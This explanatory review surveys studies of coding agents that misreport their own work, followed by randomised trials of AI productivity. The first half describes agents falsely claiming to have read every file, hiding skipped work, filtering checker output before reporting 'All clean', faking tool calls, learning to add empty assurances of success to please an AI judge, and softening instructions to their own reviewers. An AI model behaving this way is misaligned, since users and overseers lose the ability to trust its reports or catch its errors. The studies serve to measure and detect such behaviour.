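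| Decide whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Plan a software team's next two weeks from its backlog | 519 | A nightly backup reports success although it has been failing for weeks |

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' harnesses, and four models with publicly available weights ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the first three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Even the largest collection would have fit easily into the working memory of every commercial model.

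A file counts as touched if the agent received at least one line from it that appears in no other file. Lines read by a subagent, a helper to which the agent delegates part of the work, also count, but seeing only the file's name does not. A program checks this from the log without any AI judgement. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read what the agent had delivered in each of those 774 runs, along with a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched, and gave each run one of three labels.

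| Label | What the agent told the user | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | It had read files in full, including some it never touched | 409 | 52.8% |
| Omission | Nothing about the gap, but no explicit false claim either | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admission | It had left some files out | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions misleading. Together they made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 54.6% of all runs.

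In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra's omission was subtler. It truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 reported its work more honestly in one run, telling the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and calling the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

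Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models misled users in different ways. Grok-4.6, for example, made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 100 runs but did not disclose a gap in 54.

To test the judge's consistency, the researchers ran it eight times on each incomplete review. It gave the same label every time in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were between overclaim and omission. The labels are therefore stable, although they can still be wrong if the judge repeats the same mistake in every run.

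#### Whether agents should read every file

A security consultant asked to find a company's most serious risks would normally start with the code for logins and payments and search the rest for known weaknesses, rather than read every file. An agent that works this way may do a good job in less time, so 67.9% isn't a failure rate. It is fairer to expect an agent to read all of the proofs, because nobody can approve a proof they haven't read.

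But an agent could avoid a misleading report by mentioning what it had left out, and the prompt asked it to explain how it had scoped the review. The finding about honesty therefore holds even if complete coverage is an unreasonable demand. The omissions are the most debatable part of that finding, because a careful reader might take a list of what the agent inspected to mean that it didn't inspect the rest. If only explicit false claims are counted, the rate is lower but still 35.9% of all runs.

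Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of those runs came from the proof task, whose defects were harder to find. So a false claim does not indicate that a review is worse than other incomplete reviews. It is harmful because the user gets no warning and may release the payments service believing the agent has checked all of it.

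Even when the agent touched every file, it did not always review them carefully. In 17.8% of such runs, it read less than half of the lines.

#### Requiring subagents

In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that subagents don't make agents more honest.

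That conclusion is correct, but a user would care more about the share of all runs that produced a misleading report. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, so that share fell from 46% to about 31%. The user would receive fewer false assurances, even though a report on an incomplete review was less likely to disclose the gap.

The rates apply to reviews that the researchers deliberately made demanding. They used large collections with evidence spread over several files, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have affected how that model compares with the others.

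### Reports from real sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined ordinary work using SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers had agreed to make public. The researchers drew sessions at random, took one report from each, and counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted or did not support it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

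This figure doesn't account for severity. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. That mistake counts as much as the database repair that had no effect.

The researchers separately collected claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted 339 of these claims into four types. A few claims belong to more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

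| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and gave assurances that it would start normally, but it froze |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent filtered the output of a code checker down to a line showing that it had run, then reported "All clean" |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent explained a missing message by saying that a tool never prints it in trial runs, but the user had a trial run that did |
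| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version |

These shares probably exaggerate how much of the problem is overstated success, because a user notices a broken feature as soon as she tries it but may never find out that the agent gave the wrong reason for a bug. The agent's admission isn't proof of a mistake, since a sycophantic agent may concede one it didn't make. The researchers therefore also checked each claim against the log, and left another 56 unclassified because they could not settle them from the log.

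Dealing with one of these problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, but one in ten problems took more than 32. These times don't count periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they leave out the reading, thinking and testing people did between messages. Some of the agent's time also went on finishing work it would have had to do anyway.

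Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of messages in other sessions. The false reports may not explain the whole difference, because people also get annoyed when their software doesn't work.

### What developers complain about

The challenged claims came from a larger study of the same kind of data, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find and classify episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. Two experts read a sample of 200 episodes and agreed that 93% were genuine.

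In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, an agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. This happened about once every six sessions. The true number must be higher, because developers don't object to false reports they believe, and the conversations don't show problems that developers fix without mentioning them.

Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. This is weak evidence that the problem is growing, although *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites it as a sign of that. Episodes of all kinds became less frequent over the same period, so misreporting could take a larger share without becoming more common. Sessions in tools that run in a command-line window also came mostly from the later months, and misreporting was more common in these tools than in those built into a code editor.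 When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, neither showed a significant increase.

### False success on failed tasks

A benchmark can catch false reports that a user would miss, because its software checks whether the task succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task although the records show otherwise. In customer service, for example, an agent may tell a passenger that her refund is on its way when it never issued one.

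Advani examined 9,876 runs on the successor to τ-bench, of which 1,730 had failed. In 35.6% of the failures, the agent's closing message claimed success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani also looked at agents that write code to operate simulated email, shopping and payment apps. At the end of each task, the agent records either "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Because he had excluded agent designs that always record success, the rate covers only agents that were able to report failure.

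In the customer-service benchmark, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures on telecom tasks, compared with 45% on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks. The simulated customer could check the result on telecom tasks, which may be why agents claimed success less often there. But telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways, and Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis.

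### Agents that build other agents

A false report can also come from something the agent has built. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to create, extend or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The coding agents could test their work on a few example cases, and the researchers then tested the finished agents on cases the coding agents had never seen.

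The researchers compared 61 of the builders' final reports with the builders' own records. In nine reports, the builder claimed to have completed something, but the records contradicted the claim. The records did not contradict any of the reports that admitted partial failure. Among 33 products with newly added features, 13 misreported their own results when the researchers ran them. One of these was supposed to produce five kinds of output, and it reported that the job was complete even though it left four of them empty on every unseen case.

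Nine in 61 is a fairly low rate, but an accurate report can still mislead the user. Eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. A builder could truthfully report a score of 90 or more and hand over a product that barely worked. Comparing the report with the log would not reveal this, because the log contains the same unrepresentative tests.

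### Why the rates cannot be compared

The five studies count different things, and each divides by a different total.

| Study | Out of | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that left at least one file untouched | A false claim of full reading, or silence about the gap | 80.4% |
| *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* | Reports sampled from real sessions | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% |
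| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a developer objected | Misreporting of the agent's own work | 22.58% |
| Advani | Failed customer-service runs | A closing message that claims success | 35.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports by agents that built other agents | A claim of completion that the agent's records contradict | 15% |

Changing the total can change the impression completely. Advani's 35.6% of failures is only 6.2% of all runs, because most runs succeeded.

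Even when both rates cover all reports, the difference between 54.6% in OverclaimBench and 37.24% in the real sessions doesn't show that agents are more honest in real work, because the studies use different criteria and tasks. An agent that quietly skips half the files is misleading in OverclaimBench, but its report could pass in the other study if every statement in it was true. An agent that reads every file and then invents a test result would pass in OverclaimBench and fail in the other study. Smyth and colleagues chose long reviews that tempt an agent to stop early, while the developers in SWE-chat asked for whatever they needed that day.

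### Using AI to check the reports

Checking every report by hand would take up much of the time agents save, so companies often use an AI judge instead. Advani gave five AI judges a set of customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task in each. The best result for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64 on the scale used earlier for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the benchmark's full requirements for each task, which the agents had not seen, didn't help.

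Confident wording seems to have swayed the judges, who were much more likely to accept a failed run if the agent claimed success than if it admitted failure. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, Claude's score fell to 0.58.

A simple program that looks for telling words and phrases did much better, at 0.83. If people reviewed 10% of the runs, they would find 72% of the false successes using the program and 13% using the best judge. Half of the program's alarms would be false. Advani had identified the false successes partly by phrases in the closing message, which could have given the program an unfair advantage, but it did almost as well when he removed that message. Its main weakness is that it needs labelled examples of similar work. A program trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse,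 scored only about 0.7.

The judges in that experiment are now old, and each gave a single verdict on a whole run. FaithDetector, from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, uses a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to check each claim in a report against the log of the work done before the report, guided by the four types of unfaithful claim. The researchers compared it with the same model given only the report, the log and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

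| | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |
| Same model, one-line request | 60% | 79% |

FaithDetector's macro-F1, which reflects missed claims and false alarms for both faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the one-line request. It tended to be too strict when evidence was indirect. In one case it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent never checked for the file, although a successful installation normally creates it. The same team designed the detector and labelled the test claims, so its verdicts may match those labels more closely than an outsider's would. The comparison is still encouraging for people who already use an AI reviewer, because the one-line request missed four in ten unfaithful claims, and the model could find most of those with better guidance.

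### Why agents overclaim

This may be partly because training rewards agents for appearing to finish. If the grader that scores an agent's attempts during training can't distinguish a finished task from a convincing report of one, both earn the reward, and the report takes less work. Smyth and colleagues add that the same habit could arise even with a perfect grader if the training tasks were easy. An agent that finishes every task also claims to have finished every task, so its rewards don't distinguish between the two.

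Ryan Greenblatt describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 large, loosely specified tasks in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). The model tended to skip the difficult parts that a program couldn't easily check, and then claim to have finished. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking". Opus 4.6 was better but had the same problem. He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded agents for leaving out the parts where they might visibly fail. His evidence is his own experience, mostly with very difficult work and agents that ran unattended for a long time. He expects people who closely supervise an agent on routine programming to see much less of this behavior.

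According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The training didn't solve the problem, though the models might have been worse without it, and admitting that a task is impossible is different from admitting that one stopped early. Developers also report the behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it found in coding work, and Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion.

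*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes the most direct example of the mechanism, a model called Qwen-AgentWorld. The model learned to predict what a software tool would return, with an AI judge scoring its predictions. It began adding assurances of success to the predictions, which raised their scores but not their accuracy. An AI judge can therefore teach a model to give empty assurances, but Smyth and colleagues did not test how much of the overclaiming by commercial agents comes from the same cause.

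Agents may also have a poor grasp of what they have done. The agent that miscounted the to-do files had nothing to gain from the wrong total. Another agent reported that its fix was part of a pull request that had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them, so the main agent may not know when those claims are false.

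Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It seems to have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected, a mistake an agent could make without any tendency to exaggerate.

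If poor tracking alone caused the inaccurate reports, agents should sometimes report less than they had done. All nine of the contradicted reports in AgentSWE claimed too much, which fits the training explanation better. But researchers have hardly looked for reports that claim too little. Developers rarely complain that an agent did more than it reported, and OverclaimBench gives every run that touched all the files the same label, regardless of what the agent reported.

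Greenblatt's experience is also hard to explain by poor tracking alone. He found that when he asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. The information was therefore available, although the agent may not have checked it until he asked. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent that hasn't checked its work may make the kind of statement that training rewarded.

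### How readers respond

Confident wording can also sway people. Smyth and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that an assertive tone can make answers seem more factual to human raters without making them so. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing its evaluators without a matching improvement in accuracy. Writers who ask for a fact-check and developers who ask for a repair both face this problem, because they can judge how thorough the reply is more easily than how thorough the work was.

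Research suggests that programmers depend on what assistants say about their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers described supervising agents after the fact, through the agents' output, explanations and summaries of changes. In an experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues, one participant relied on a comment in AI-written code that described something the code didn't do.

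None of these studies measured how much a confident work report changes what a developer checks. But in Tang and colleagues' study, most recorded fixes depended on a developer who didn't simply believe the report. Among the episodes where the log showed a problem being resolved, the agent acted after the developer objected in 91.49% and fixed the problem unprompted in only 2.99%.

### Checks for a work report

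The easiest check is Greenblatt's question, whether the agent completed all its instructions. Asking takes a few seconds and may expose skipped work, but the answer is another self-report. A better check is to identify what record would show that each important claim is true, and then look at it.

| Claim | What to look at |
|---|---|
| "I read all 240 files" | The list of opened files in the log |
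| "All tests pass" | The command, its full output and the number of tests that ran |
| "The fix is live" | The version now running |
| "This solves the error" | The result of repeating the action that failed |
| "I only corrected the grammar" | A marked-up comparison with the original draft |

The full output matters because an agent may show only part of it, as in the "All clean" report. It's also safer to use a log that the harness writes and the agent can't edit, because a record the agent can alter is no more trustworthy than its report. In one extreme case, the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it investigated.

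Users can also ask agents to write reports that are easier to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends that agents state, for each claim of success, the version it applies to, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything still unverified. The agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in could have reported that this test took 19 milliseconds and that it had not yet tried the real program, so the user would have known what to test next. The researchers haven't tested whether reports in this form lead to better decisions.

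A second agent can do some of the checking if it starts in a fresh session and has access to the log. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, tells such reviewers not to trust existing descriptions of the work, and finds that the reviewers give a reasonable picture of it in fairly simple cases. They are much more likely to miss cheating if he doesn't tell them what kind to look for. He also found that when an agent launches its own reviewer, its instructions sometimes make the review less critical, so the user should write them instead.

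Nobody has time to verify every sentence in an assistant's report, and many errors, such as a miscount of to-do files, are harmless. But if the assistant says a fix is in the version about to go to customers, someone should check that before the release.

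## Randomised trials of working with an assistant

A developer who has checked an agent's work still can't tell whether she would have finished sooner without the agent, because she did the task only once. Comparing developers who use an assistant with colleagues who don't won't answer the question either. If the users finish 30% more work, the assistant may have helped them, or the fastest programmers may have been the first to try it.

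In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets the assistant or which tasks it can help with. Fast programmers and easy tasks are then equally likely to end up on either side, so a large difference in results probably comes from the assistant. Chance balances the sides only on average, so a small trial can still put more of the hard tasks on one side. Participants also know whether they have the assistant, which may affect how hard they try. Field trials compare having AI with not having it, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out, so they can't show what a company would gain by switching to a better model.

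### Tasks, people or teams

If researchers randomise tasks, every participant works both with and without the assistant. Differences in skill between participants then largely cancel out, so even a small group can provide a useful result. The weakness is that participants usually choose which tasks to submit and can hold some back. If researchers randomise people instead, each person has AI for every task or for none. METR (2026) expects this to reduce the holding back of tasks but to lead more people to refuse to take part. Randomising people also requires more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

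Randomising individuals can give a misleading result when they work together. Suppose half the developers in a team get an assistant and submit 12 pull requests a month instead of 10. The other half have to review the extra code, so they submit 9 instead of 10. Comparing the two halves shows a gain of 33% (12 against 9), although the team has gained only 5% (21 against 20). Randomising whole teams avoids this error, but a company with 500 developers in 25 teams then has only 25 teams to compare, and one unusually good team can distort the result.

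### Early trials with Copilot and ChatGPT

In a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, Peng and colleagues gave freelance programmers a single task, to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 56% less time, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 21% to 89%. The researchers checked quality with automatic tests that the programmers could see. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that most development work is nothing like this task, and suspect that the model had seen many similar programs in training.

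*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, covers three experiments with developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large American firm. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). The experiments counted each pull request as a completed task. This count doesn't measure code quality, and a developer can raise it by splitting one change into two.

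*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites gains of 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture from giving people access to Copilot, both below the combined 26%. Either the third firm gained much more, or the analyses measured different things, with one measuring the effect of having access to an assistant and the other the effect of using it. If half of those with access use it and each gains 20%, the average gain from access is 10%.

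The two percentages are also on different scales, since the 26% is an increase in tasks completed and the 56% is a reduction in time per task. Someone who needs 56% less time per task can do 127% more tasks in the same hours, so the gain on the set task was much larger than the gain in the companies, by more than the difference between 26% and 56%. Less experienced developers gained more in both studies.

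The best-known trial for prose is Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks suited to their occupations, paid for good work, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time. Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and gave the ChatGPT group grades 18% higher on average. The gap between strong and weak writers also shrank. The tasks were self-contained, so the results may not carry over to a report that depends on months of discussion with a client.

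### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues, at METR, wanted to test AI on real work while keeping the definition of a task fixed. They recruited 16 open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, with a limit of about two hours per task, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the AI tasks into smaller ones.

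The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task, including changes that reviewers asked for. Each project's usual review served as the check on quality, and the pull requests looked similar in quality whether or not AI was allowed.

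On average, the developers took 34% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. But judging by their own forecasts, those tasks were slightly harder, which can happen by chance in a small trial. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers had expected the opposite. The table shows what the averages mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

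| | Time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 minutes | −20% |
| Measured result | 119 minutes | +19% |

In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the assistant, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

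Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found supporting evidence for five. Four were that the developers knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The fifth was that developers were too optimistic about AI. This matters because using AI was optional, so developers who used it only when it saved time would not have been slowed down. The trial had too few tasks to establish how much any one cause contributed.

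#### Why the developers misjudged

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They had years of practice at this, because anyone who finishes a task learns how long it took. But finishing a task with AI doesn't show how long it would have taken without it, or the reverse, so developers can use AI for hundreds of hours and still be wrong about its effect on their speed.

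That explains how the belief could persist but not why it was too favourable. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM's staff writer that the trial does not fully answer this question (Davison, *Does AI really make coding faster?*). Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, so a plausible but untested guess is that they may have remembered the work as taking less time than it did.

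The evidence that developers misjudged AI is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, but even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' belief in a 20% saving was 22 percentage points too optimistic. This finding applies only to their average, because each person completed about 15 tasks, far too few to show whether that person was right. One participant's interval ran from a 40% speed-up to a 200% slowdown.

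The 39-point gap also can't be assumed to apply to every later claim about AI and speed, because the tools had changed by May 2026 and METR (2026) then knew of no other study that had collected beliefs and experimental results about the same outcome from the same people. But METR remains wary of self-estimates. When Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, METR called the answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate comes from company data, not a trial, and a company can speed up for reasons other than faster staff.

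#### Objections to the trial

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against many readers' explanation that the developers lacked practice, though the trial can't rule out that someone with a thousand hours would have done better.

Others objected to the hourly pay, which might have encouraged developers to work slowly. This would bias the comparison only if it slowed them more when they had AI. Paying a bonus for each finished task would have caused a worse problem, because developers could have earned more by splitting up tasks or lowering their standards.

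A better objection is that developers may have done more work on the tasks where they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work on those tasks. The extra lines may include both useful additions and wordier code that did the same job. Becker and colleagues could not settle this, although the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the rest.

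The main limitation of the result is the age of the tools. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the agent in Cursor had limited capabilities and that developers worked alongside it instead of leaving it to finish on its own. Becker and colleagues wrote that more reliable or faster systems could reverse the result. They also thought AI might already help a lot on new projects or unfamiliar code. In their trial, AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best.

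#### One participant's experience

One of the 16 developers maintains jsdom, a JavaScript implementation of much of a web browser's engine. He completed his 19 tasks on weekends in March and April 2025. One task that he did with AI took more than four hours, though he had expected it to take half an hour. He wondered whether the random assignment had given him an unlucky set of tasks to do with AI. But he had both overestimated and underestimated how long tasks would take, with AI and without it, and he decided that the average over many tasks was a better guide than the tasks that had gone worst.

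His account helps explain the slowdown. When he asked the agent to write tests, it did not follow the project's conventions, although the neighbouring folders were full of examples. He had to check each test and rewrite his instructions. When he objected to adding a constant that is not in the official web specification, Gemini produced long arguments for it. Without AI, he wrote code he knew well and had no distractions.

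He still enjoyed the repetitive tasks more with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. He doubted that inexperience explained his results, since he found the agent easy to learn. If he did the work again, he would write detailed instructions for all the AI tasks, run the tasks at the same time and review one agent's code while the others worked. The trial had him work on one task at a time, so it couldn't test that approach.

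### The follow-up published in February 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become popular. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones, some of whom worked on smaller and younger projects. They completed more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As in the first trial, they described each task before learning whether they could use AI on it.

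| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates are too uncertain to establish that the effect reversed from +19% to −18%. Only ten people contributed to the second estimate, and the two intervals overlap between +2% and +9%, so both include a small slowdown. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part and what they worked on.

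METR considers its new data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of AI's greatest enthusiasts. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

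A few developers also left tasks unfinished after those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If people give up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finish are easier than average, which makes working without AI look faster than it is. Some participants also produced different work in the two conditions, such as more tests or documentation in one of them, so the completion times were not always for equivalent work.

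### How withheld tasks hide a saving

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. All ten would take 100 hours without AI and 80 with it, a saving of 20%. The trial can measure that saving only if she submits all ten tasks.

| Tasks she submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving the trial would find |
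|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| Eight, keeping back two that AI helps with | 80 | 70 | 12.5% |
| Six, keeping back all four that AI helps with | 60 | 60 | 0% |

In all three cases, the coin flip makes a fair comparison among the tasks she submits, but that comparison leaves out the tasks she keeps back. Recruiting a thousand developers who behave as she does would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong about their work as a whole.

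Withholding tasks can even reverse the result. If AI also adds an hour to each of the other six tasks, perhaps because she has to correct its mistakes, all ten take 86 hours with AI instead of 100, a saving of 14%. If she withholds the four that AI halves, the remaining six take 60 hours without AI and 66 with it, so the trial shows a 10% slowdown. This may also have affected METR's first trial, in which one participant recalled holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. METR thinks the practice became much more common later, as developers came to expect more from AI.

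For these reasons, METR believes its late-2025 estimates probably understate the benefit. It adds that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. The size of the error depends on how much AI would have helped with the missing tasks, and the trial has no data on them.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the independent analyst TFD (2026) made rough estimates of the time saved with AI. Across all developers, the average saving was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most, which raised the estimated overall saving to 20%.

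TFD rightly warns that this 20% is not a best guess. METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference. On the other hand, no calculation based on the submitted tasks can account for a withheld task that AI would have cut from 20 hours to two. The analysis is most useful for showing that the benefit may vary with the task, and that developers' forecasts may help predict where it will be larger, even though their overall estimates were far off in the first trial.

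### Timing people who run several agents

Even with every task included, METR would have had trouble deciding how long some of them took. Suppose a developer could fix a bug herself in 40 minutes. Instead she spends 5 minutes writing instructions for an agent, works on something else for 45 minutes while it runs, and spends 10 minutes reviewing the result. The fix is ready after 60 minutes, 50% longer than if she had done it herself, but it took only 15 minutes of her attention, which is 62.5% less.

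Someone waiting for an urgent repair cares about the 60 minutes, while an employer who wants more work from the same staff cares about the 15. Developers in the trial reported their own times, and some told METR that this was hard because they worked on unrelated tasks while an agent was running.

Counting only attention can make AI look better than it is. If checking on the agent breaks her concentration, her other task may take ten minutes longer than usual. If she can't use AI on that task, the trial counts the extra ten minutes as time spent working without AI. With five agents running, she may not be able to divide her time between tasks at all. Researchers could instead compare everything a person finishes in a week with AI and in a week without it. But they would need to judge the value of different mixtures of work, and persuade people to give up their agents for a week.

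Time savings may depend a good deal on how many agents a person uses. METR (2026) analysed work records from seven of its technical staff and estimated that tasks done with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. Running more agents at once may have contributed to the higher figures. METR treats its estimates as a loose upper limit on the true benefit, partly because they cover only the tasks people chose to give to Claude Code.

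Speed is also a poorer guide to value when AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might spend one hour using an agent to build an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. She has saved nine hours only if she would otherwise have built it by hand. If she would have made do with a simple graph, the benefit is the interactive chart's improvement over that graph, which may be very small.

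### What happens after the task

A trial that ends when participants finish their task can miss problems that appear later. Borg (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other developers to extend, in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. Others were then randomly assigned some of this code to extend without AI. Code developed with AI was not significantly easier or harder to extend than code developed without it. This counts against the fear that AI-assisted code is always harder to maintain, but one round of changes to one application can't show what happens to a company's code over several years.

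People may also learn less when they use an assistant. Anthropic ran a trial in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library, either with AI or by writing all the code themselves. The AI group finished only slightly sooner and averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for the others. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, rather than the 17% that PPC Land reports. Saving a few minutes would not be worth learning less for a developer who will use the library every day, but it may be for somebody who needs it once.

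### Recent trials of writing

Newer writing trials have found smaller time savings than Noy and Zhang did. In Jo and Raghavan's short-story trial, people with GPT-5 mini spent an average of 18.6 minutes writing, about 10% less than the 20.6 minutes spent by people without it. Jo and Raghavan suggest that rewards for originality or quality discouraged people from simply accepting the assistant's text, and that reading and revising its suggestions took time.

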